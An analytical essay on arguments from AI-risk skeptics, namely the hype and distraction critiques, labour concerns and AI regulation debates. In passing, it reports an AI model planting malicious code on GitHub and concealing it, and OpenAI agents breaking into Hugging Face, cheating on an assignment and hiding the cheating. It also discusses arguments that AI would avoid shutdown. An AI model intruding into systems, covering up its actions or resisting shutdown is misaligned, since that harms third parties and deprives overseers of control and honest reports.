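Thorstad (2026) addresses the arguments about AI directly in his more recent *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, but denies that an AI would therefore seize it at humanity's expense. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about people that they would be willing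 to disempower them permanently.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show this mathematically by counting. They proved that, in a certain model, most ways of assigning values to outcomes favor keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad answers that a count isn't a probability. A man who meets an old lady could help her across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of ranking those four outcomes put a crime first, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values come from his upbringing rather than a random draw, just as an AI's values come from its training.

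That is a good reply to the counting argument. His reply to the worry that training may produce the wrong goals is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. But an AI can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Claude Mythos Preview put malicious code on GitHub and covered it up, though it could presumably have explained why that was wrong. Such incidents are still very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, and nobody can use them to calculate how likely such an attempt is. Thorstad's paper shows that two leading arguments for catastrophe have gaps. This is a reason to lower a high estimate that rests on them, but it doesn't establish that the risk is tiny.

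### Deciding without an agreed number

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay drew replies within weeks. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that changes with the evidence. Scott Alexander had already defended putting probabilities on one-off events, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. They object to the estimates of AI catastrophe, which they consider badly supported, and to using them in policy.

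Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament, thinks such numbers can help policymakers. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends forecasts of unique events and adds that stating beliefs as probabilities makes it possible to hold people to account for their predictions about AI. Governments also regularly have to act on uncertain judgments, as when they decide whether to send troops or bail out a bank without a reliable base rate for the outcome.

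A decision about a safety rule implies an assumption about the risk, even if nobody gives a number. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. On cost alone, the rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.01%, since 0.1 × 0.0001 × $100 trillion = $1 billion. A government that rejects the rule because nobody can justify an estimate acts as if the risk were lower than that. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the risk would have to be above 10%. Two people who estimate the risk at 0.4% and 3% should therefore both accept the cheaper rule and reject the more expensive one, despite their disagreement. The tournament's two groups behaved somewhat like this, as both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

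Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they also rule out restricting AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, objected in the comments on AI Snake Oil that the same uncertainty applies to their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would increase it, or why a policy shouldn't also have to do well if the risk is high.

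The skeptics answer that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. That is a reasonable rule for laws about speech, but governments do the opposite with new drugs and require the company to show that its product is safe before selling it. Which rule suits AI depends on values and on who would be harmed, and better forecasts wouldn't settle it.

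They also warn against a version of Pascal's wager, in which extinction is so bad that even a minuscule chance of it outweighs everything else. The warning is fair, but many people who worry about AI don't argue this way. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) argues that it is unreasonable to think the risk is negligible, or to ignore it if it isn't. Chappell holds that people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years and can't be confident that humanity would long survive it, which makes the risk larger than some that people already insure against.

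### Warnings with dates

Some warnings have become more specific since the essay came out. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) says the AI 2027 scenario predicts superhuman AI by 2027 and either utopia or the end of humanity by 2030.

A warning with a near date is easier to test than a forecast for 2100. Suppose one person gives an AI takeover within three years a 30% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. The result favors the second person's estimate by about 1.4 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.70). This is weak evidence, but much stronger than the 1.009 to 1 in the earlier example. But a short deadline doesn't make an estimate better founded, because a takeover has no more of a reference class than extinction does.

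## The argument that talk of doom serves AI companies and hides present harm

Some critics of AI focus more on who gains from talk of catastrophe than on how likely a catastrophe is. They write about labor, ethics and corporate power, and they think the harm AI companies cause today deserves the attention that extinction gets. McNamee (2026) argues in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype* that the industry talked about existential risk to make AI seem inevitable and to spare its makers blame. McNamee once invested in Google and Facebook and now expects AI to change society for the worse.

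These critics often combine three separate claims. Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, argues in one sentence that stories about chatbots that turn on their creators make the products look far more capable than they are and distract regulators from the damage the products already do. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres add that both the pursuit and the fear of superintelligence come from an ideology. Each claim could be true without the others, since a warning can advertise a product without distracting anyone, and an idea can be right even if it has an ugly history.

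### What the labor and ethics writers add

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, wrote *The AI Con* (2025) and host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, where they criticize examples of AI hype one at a time, often line by line. Bender's main argument, which comes from linguistics, is that people automatically look for a mind behind fluent text, so they credit an LLM with understanding and intentions that it may not have. In Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, she describes AI agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software so that they take random actions in the world. She is right that fluency misleads people, but "random" is a poor description of agents that can finish a day's programming work.

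Hanna directs research at DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute. Gebru founded it in 2021, after she lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of language models. DAIR focuses particularly on data workers, the people who label training examples and sort through violent material for low pay. Discussions of what a model might do in ten years easily leave these workers out.

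Brian Merchant's newsletter Blood in the Machine draws on the history of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Merchant thinks people misremember them as enemies of technology, when they were fighting employers who used machines to cut their pay. Paris Marx criticizes Silicon Valley's promises about the future in the newsletter Disconnect and the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. Edward Ongweso Jr. writes about political economy in The Tech Bubble. White describes its subject as how people finance, develop and deploy technologies, and how this affects work and politics. That overlaps with Zitron's financial argument, but Ongweso is also interested in who holds power if the investments succeed.

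### Criti-hype and the pause letter

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks "criti-hype". Suppose a company announces that its software will soon do everyone's job and that this will be wonderful, and a critic replies that it will be terrible. The critic has accepted the doubtful claim that the software will do everyone's job, and readers who distrust advertisements may now believe it too. Horning writes in *The postman always rings twice* that Vinsel thinks this often happens because researchers can get funding to study the speculative risks of new technologies.

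*Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies the term to the best-known open letter about AI. In the letter, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter. His foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

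The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google. Four of its authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harm from AI is already here and comes from people and companies that deploy it. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on AI-generated media, but thought fearmongering overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to deal with the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, fake images and text, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also rejected the letter's suggestion that society must "adapt" to AI, since companies choose to build larger models for profit.

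Margaret Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harm was a privilege some people did not have. The institute denied ignoring it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a page on which the institute acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers. The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. The letter asked companies to stop building larger models, so it didn't treat them as inevitable either, and the disagreement was mostly about which harm to address first.

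### Whether warnings of doom crowd out present harm

Marx's example of a present harm is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. The shooter killed two relatives at home, then five students and a teacher at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent scenarios, but its leadership decided not to tell the authorities. The shooter opened a second account and, according to a *Mother Jones* report that Marx cites, got help from ChatGPT in planning the attack over eight months.

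Several news organizations investigated the case, and OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits, including one from the province. But Marx's complaint is about regulation. Lawsuits came only after the deaths, which a rule requiring companies to report such threats might have prevented. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly complains that debating whether AI will bring apocalypse or redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons.

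Researchers have tested the part of the distraction claim that concerns ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harm or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

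The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. "Not significant" means that, after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, the effect could easily be due to chance.

| Rating | February or May | June |
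|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

If the headlines distracted people, the lower three rows should be negative. Only one figure is, and that drop did not recur in the larger June study. The two impact results average a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to matter much. People also rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm, even after reading about extinction.

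This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. People could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, treats the experiments as evidence that talk of doom doesn't distract individuals, but not as evidence that it doesn't distract the institutions that decide what to fund and regulate.

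By late 2023 politicians were discussing existential risk in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, as *Big bang, low bar* notes in a reply to a *Nature* editorial against such talk. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that this talk had displaced other concerns and found few. California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the team has a stake in the question, but anyone can check what the laws cover. We can't know, however, which laws politicians would have passed if they had never heard of superintelligence.

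Bender and Hanna's own examples give the argument mixed support. They complain that Senator Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine AI forums entirely to existential risk, but that left eight for other subjects. They have a better case against Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime ally of labor, whose panel in April 2026 mentioned jobs and data centers only in passing. The time it spent on superintelligence could have gone to wages. A few weeks earlier, though, Sanders had appeared with unions of nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers to talk about AI. Nathalie Maréchal, the podcast's guest, attended and thought Sanders was "really on point" apart from a few remarks about doom.

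Talk of extinction may be a poor way for companies to distract people, if that is their aim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, report that campaigns about extinction have not mobilized the public for long. Concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This difference also gives people who fear extinction a practical reason to campaign about present harm.

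### Whether the warnings are advertising

The advertising claim is plausible up to a point. A manager who hears that AI might overpower humanity may well conclude that it can do routine work such as answering customers' emails. *Moderate apocalypses*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes a critic who thinks that warnings help OpenAI's marketing whether or not its staff believe them, because OpenAI can present itself as the only company fit to handle something so dangerous. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, similarly argues that companies' constant talk of AGI makes the course they have chosen look inevitable.

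The headline experiments slightly support this, because people who read about existential risk thought AI was more capable of causing such harm. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask whether anyone would buy or invest in a product. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused the investment boom. They think it's more likely that ChatGPT impressed investors, and that the resulting rush to build AI made other people worry.

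The claim also does not explain well why so many people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. A one-sentence statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but so did Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. In 2025 a broader group called for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. According to the Center for AI Safety, which itself campaigns on the subject, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right.

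In 2023, Free Press published a coalition letter that objected to former executives who become activists after profiting from the systems they built. It is reasonable to resent that, but people who have already made their money have less reason to advertise those systems.

People who still work at AI companies are a harder case, because many of them own shares. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter asking for preparations that would make it possible to slow AI development later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised it for not demanding an immediate slowdown and not spelling out the full danger, so that people with different views could sign. The letter would be odd advertising, since it leaves out the frightening part and asks for a way to slow development of the companies' own product.

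OpenAI also seems to have discouraged some warnings. In 2024, according to Swoboda and colleagues, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its employee agreements stopped staff from telling regulators about safety risks. If the whistleblowers were right, OpenAI saw at least some talk of danger as bad for business, though a company could still want to advertise danger while controlling who describes it.

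A more useful test of a company's warning is how much it hurts the company. Admitting that something has gone wrong does a company much more harm than talking about a superintelligence ten years away, which does almost none and may impress investors. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that one of the models involved was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had deactivated the model and locked its own researchers out of it. Fortune reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the level of danger at which OpenAI had promised to pause development.

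McNamee describes the same attack as a possible felony and a sign of negligence. The attack is a fair reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't fit well with his claim that existential risk is all hype. AI agents that break into another company's systems are an early, limited example of what people who fear losing control of AI have warned about.

Hanna and Maréchal would probably answer that this way of talking lets people off too lightly. In the May episode, Hanna objected that a speaker on Sanders's panel blamed autonomous systems instead of whoever connects them to something critical. Maréchal compared AI to nuclear weapons, which nobody thinks have agency, because people decide to build and launch them. People also decided to build OpenAI's agents, but the agents apparently attacked Hugging Face without anyone there deciding that they should, and a bomb can't choose its own target.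 A court can hold the company liable for what its agents did, and engineers still need to find out why the agents did it.

### Whether it matters where the fear came from

DAIR's *TESCREAL* page expands the acronym, which Gebru and Torres coined in 2023, as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements hope to use technology to take humanity far beyond its present limits. Effective altruists try to do the most good with the money and time they have, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive much of the effort to build AGI and descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think people who promise an AI utopia and people who fear extinction share a worldview. Bender and Hanna also treat the two camps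 as "flip sides of the same coin", in the words of KQED's introduction to an interview with them.

The camps share some history. The LPE Project, which publishes on law and political economy, points out that the technology investor Peter Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's research institute. But Yudkowsky now wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, so a donor's hopes are a poor guide to what the recipient will argue.

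The origin of an idea matters when an argument depends on the values that came with it. Bender mocks the longtermist estimate that 10^58 people might live in the future. If that many did, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion would be worth 10^34 lives, more than anyone could save today. Someone who rejects longtermism can reject that calculation and still worry about AI, because a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. They would need separate evidence for the 1%, and eugenics has no bearing on that evidence.

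Where a claim comes from also matters when it rests on someone's judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger share of the experts than of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. This is a reason to give the experts' estimates less weight, since they may have become experts because they were already worried. But it doesn't justify dismissing an argument whose steps anyone can check, such as the argument that training may give an AI the wrong goals.

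Gebru and Torres also object to AGI on grounds that don't depend on its history. In the summary by Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that developers can't make a system safe when its applications are "undefined". Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a particular use, but a machine meant to do everything has no defined set of uses to test. Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude, for very different reasons, that nobody should build AGI's more powerful successors with current methods.

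### Jobs

The labor writers' best argument is that an employer can replace people with software that does the work badly, if the software is cheap enough. This would hold even if all three claims about doom were wrong. Suppose a company pays a translator $60,000 a year and could instead spend $10,000 on AI and a few hours of checking. The company gains from the switch unless the worse translations cost it more than $50,000 in sales. Whether or not the company gains, the translator loses a job and the customers get a worse product.

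Merchant reported on a case like this in 2025. Duolingo, the language-learning app company, had announced that it would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. A former contractor told Merchant that this was nothing new. The company had cut about a tenth of its contractors at the end of 2023 and more in 2024, and AI had taken over work first from translators and then from writers. Cuts like these are easy to miss, because contractors don't count as employees and their work can end without a layoff announcement.

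A case like this also shows a weakness in calling AI a con. Maréchal says it is a fallacy that machines could replace everything people do, because much of her own work is mentoring and negotiating. She may be right, but an employer who believes the advertisements can lay people off anyway. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, also by critics of the industry, calls it dangerously inadequate to dismiss AI as a scam or a bubble while a jobs crisis unfolds. West (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that the public could lose jobs whether or not the AI bubble bursts, especially if everything goes as the industry intends.

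The national figures for 2026 are consistent with there being many cases like Duolingo's, but don't prove it. According to the November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the decline to reduced hiring, which fits the labor writers' account, because a company that gives new work to AI doesn't have to dismiss anyone.

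The timing fits less well, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few employers could have replaced many people with it. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so other causes probably explain at least the early part of the decline. National totals can't show how much AI has contributed since. A more informative study would compare hiring for the same occupations at companies that adopted AI early and at similar companies that did not.

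AI companies also predict mass layoffs, as McNamee notes, and those predictions promote their products as much as predictions of doom do. The labor writers are still right to take job losses seriously, because they have evidence from outside the companies, such as the accounts of people who lost work. By the same standard, a company's interest in talking about dangerous AI is a reason to look for independent evidence of the danger rather than assume there is none.

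## What the writers want governments to do

The March 2023 letter asking for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 divided the skeptics within days. Marcus signed it, while Narayanan and Kapoor called it misleading. All three thought that LLMs often get facts wrong and that the letter exaggerated the models' abilities, so they disagreed more about policy than about the technology.

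Marcus did not help write the letter. When it came out, he asked how anyone could tell whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design. He signed because he wanted companies to be cautious until people understood the risks better. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he added that LLMs were not close to AGI but could still "rip apart our social fabric", because irresponsible companies were rapidly giving unreliable systems to huge numbers of people.

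Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that a pause would do nothing about models already in use. The news site CNET, for example, had drafted 77 financial advice articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought it was too late to contain LLMs, because a model about as capable as GPT-3 could run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection rules, which could differ between a search engine and a medical app.

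### Why unreliable AI might need strict rules

Marcus mostly argues for regulation on the grounds that a product can need strict rules because it fails, and that failures matter more when more people use the product. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000 and had 50 million conversations a day would give dangerous advice 500 times a day.

In May 2023 Marcus testified to the US Senate beside OpenAI's Sam Altman. Both asked for a new US agency, an international body, and licenses for models above a certain level of risk, according to The Decoder's *AI critic Marcus and OpenAI's Altman push for regulation*. The agency would review models before and after release and could recall them.

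In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) compared the system he wanted to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug may go on sale. A company that wanted to release an AI system to many people would have to submit a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe, and outside experts could demand more data. Researchers running a small trial might only have to register it. He also wanted companies to be liable for some indirect harm, such as misinformation that other people mass-produce with their tools.

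Carpenter and Ezell warn in *An FDA for AI* that a simple version of drug approval would suit the most advanced AI badly. Gebru and Torres's objection that a general-purpose system has no defined uses to test also applies to drug-style approval. Unlike a drug, a chatbot may be changed by its maker every few weeks.

By 2026 Marcus had doubts too. State legislators had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in the previous year, and Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026), in *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any*, proposed a way to judge them:

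1. Replace "AI" in the bill with "software". If existing law already covers the harm, officials should explain how it applies instead of adding a new law.
2. If it doesn't, weigh the benefits for safety and national security against the effects on innovation and competition.
3. Check that the rule targets whoever can prevent the harm, that people can't easily switch to an unregulated substitute, that legislators can revise the rule, and that an agency can enforce it.

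They concluded that mandatory government approval of the most advanced models fails this test because most harm arises when people use a model, open models would escape the rule, and no agency has the expertise to run the approval process. They argued that approval would also protect the four or five companies that can afford the paperwork. Yet the same article credits Marcus with proposing FDA-like vetting to the Senate in 2023.

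His 2023 plan covered large-scale deployment rather than every new model, so the two positions are not quite opposites. But when OpenAI releases a new model in ChatGPT, it deploys it to a huge number of people at once, so the difference would often disappear in practice. He did not give up on testing altogether. Sonnenfeld and colleagues would accept a narrower rule for models that could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

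In June, Marcus again seemed to want the government to do more. He called President Trump's new system of pre-release tests a step in the right direction but too weak, because it was voluntary and mostly about cybersecurity. Sawyer (2026) reposted his comments in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*. A month earlier, Marcus and his co-authors had praised voluntary disclosure as an example to follow, after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and shared what it had found with the government and other companies. Governments could make tests mandatory without requiring approval, but they would still have to decide what happens when a model fails one.

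### Resilience or limits on who may build AI

Narayanan and Kapoor had made much the same case against licensing in June 2023, a month after the Senate hearing. Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* begins with the difficulty of enforcement. Training an image classifier of a given quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If LLMs followed the same path, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later, and far more people could afford to train one without a license. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, had cost less than $1 million.

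The writers use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear weapons treaties, for limits on who may build or hold powerful AI. These limits include licenses and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits would leave a few companies in control and make everyone else depend on those companies. An attacker who finds a flaw in a model used by thousands of apps can attack all of them. If every employer screens résumés with the same model, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects may not get an interview anywhere.

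The writers argue that licensing would be impossible to enforce and would also crush competition. Both could be true, since licensing could burden startups that obey the law without stopping criminals who ignore it. But this weakens their argument against licensing as a safeguard against loss of control. The companies most likely to build a dangerous new system first are few, well known and mostly law-abiding, so a license could bind them even if it never stopped a criminal from using an older model.

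Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover quickly whatever AI turns out to do. For example, governments could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Those measures would also stop an attacker who had learned the methods from a library rather than from AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate policies that should help in any future from those that could backfire. They count early warning systems, whistleblower protection, research funding and support for a free press among the policies that should help in any future. Open models and more competition could backfire, because they would spread power among more people but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend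 pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that changed its mind about open models could restrict only later ones, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

They returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They now thought nonproliferation would gain a few months at most, because open models were close behind the best closed ones. They also feared that governments would keep demanding more control as the limits failed. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

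However, a delay of a few months can support resilience if defenders use the time to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. They also call export controls on chips a modest measure. Their case is therefore stronger against relying on delay alone than against any use of delay.

They acknowledge the main weakness of their plan, which is that it depends on Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their defenses. They write that the US government is not known for doing such things well. A license is a cruder tool, but it requires far fewer people to act.

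### The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 Marcus backed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that many people who fear human extinction from AI also supported. It would have made developers of very large models liable if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. Wiener's office gave a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and an attack with biological weapons as examples in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

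Legislators weakened the bill in August. The new version no longer let California's attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and no longer required developers to certify their safety tests under penalty of perjury. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus was upset by the changes but still wanted the bill to pass. A law professor had told him that developers already had a legal duty to take reasonable care, but that the duty can't deter people who don't know about it. Marcus also valued the bill's protection for whistleblowers, and feared that nobody would attempt another such law if this one failed.

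Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three prominent AI scientists who warn of catastrophe, also supported the bill, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. Marcus and Bengio agreed on liability even though they had argued publicly about neural networks in 2019.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and other opponents used arguments that skeptics had made familiar. In a letter that Marcus quotes, Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She also thought the bill had little evidence behind it, according to From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*. A reader who commented on Marcus's post was even more skeptical about LLMs than Marcus, and thought they posed none of the dangers in the bill, so passing it would officially endorse the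 industry's hype.

Lofgren's first complaint is a better argument for additional laws than against this one. Wiener replied that California was considering many other AI bills and that he had supported several, including some on deepfakes. Legislators who say a safety bill neglects discrimination can show they mean it by voting for a bill against discrimination.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he objected to the bill because it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Narayanan and Kapoor also want rules to depend on how people use AI. They say the bill's opponents included self-interested companies but also scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority.

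### Data, work and limits on use

The ethics and labor writers start from harm that has already happened. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna point to wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. Governments can address this harm by limiting what the police or a landlord may do with software, however capable it is. In DAIR's reply to the pause letter, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors also wanted companies that build AI systems to be accountable for what those systems produce.

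The writers support artists and publishers on data rights, but their proposals differ. In his answers to the Senate, Marcus said companies should train on copyrighted work only with the owner's consent, which would let each artist refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor have suggested taxing AI companies to pay for art and journalism. A tax would support artists who can't prove that a company used their work, but it wouldn't let them refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest mandatory negotiations under a regulator, because publishers can't currently bargain with AI companies as a group.

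Collective bargaining could likewise give workers some say before an employer hands their jobs to AI. It would have done little for the contractors who lost work at Duolingo, because US labor law protects bargaining by employees but not by independent contractors.

Zitron is not known to have proposed a law on AI. His complaints about Anthropic's revenue figures would support stricter rules on what private companies tell investors, but that is an inference from his writing. He has less reason than the others to design a licensing system, since he expects the AI companies to run out of money.

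### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far stricter bill than SB 1047, partly in response to the July attack on Hugging Face involving more than 1,000 OpenAI agents. The agents were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

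The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is much broader than the usual meaning because AI would only have to match people. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to match people. A model that proves famous theorems and finishes a day's programming work arguably meets that part of the definition already.

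People who think superintelligence is impossible have little reason to object to a ban on it alone, since they believe the ban would forbid something that can't happen. They could still object to the broad definition and the pause, which would affect real products. They can also disapprove of the companies pursuing superintelligence. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objects to how a small group of companies is trying to develop AI.

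In the table, "no stated position" means that the writer is not known to have taken one.

| | Licensing of powerful models | Open weights | Liability for harm | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | For in 2023; by 2026 against general approval, for narrower testing | No stated position, but warns that open models can escape national rules | For, including some indirect harm | No stated position |
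| Narayanan and Kapoor | Against | For, cautiously | Useful, but causes are hard to prove and it may discourage development | No stated position on the bill; against nonproliferation in general |
| Ethics and labor writers | No stated position | No stated position | For, in DAIR's statement | No stated position on the bill; Bender and Hanna reject the idea behind it |
| Zitron | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position |

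### Measures that both sides accept

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with many people who fear superintelligence that AI companies should disclose more, submit to audits and give outside safety researchers legal protection. People can support these measures without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, and the evidence they produce could change minds on either side. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were preparing a joint statement with the AI 2027 team, and wrote in AI as Normal Technology that common ground on policy matters more than agreement about the future.

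In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor still found no concrete federal action on them. The states have done more. California's SB 53, a later and milder law than SB 1047, requires the largest developers to disclose safety information and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires such reports within 72 hours.

These state laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Marcus had already joined state legislators in opposing an attempt by Congress to override them, in the letter *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues). He had also complained in 2024 that a patchwork of state laws could stifle AI development, and he would prefer a good federal law. Sonnenfeld and colleagues would let Congress override conflicting state rules only if a federal law served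 the same purpose.

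## Who reads, quotes and consults the newsletters

Marcus on AI has the largest mailing list of the newsletters in the table below. Marcus's figure comes from his Marcus on AI page, and Narayanan and Kapoor's comes from a description on their own page. Zitron gave the two earlier figures for his newsletter in *Thank You*, a post from the end of 2024. *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025) cites the latest figure from a profile in *Wired*.

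| Newsletter | Audience | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus on AI | Over 123,000 subscribers | Undated |
| AI as Normal Technology | Over 60,000 readers | Undated |
| Where's Your Ed At | 22,000 subscribers | End of 2023 |
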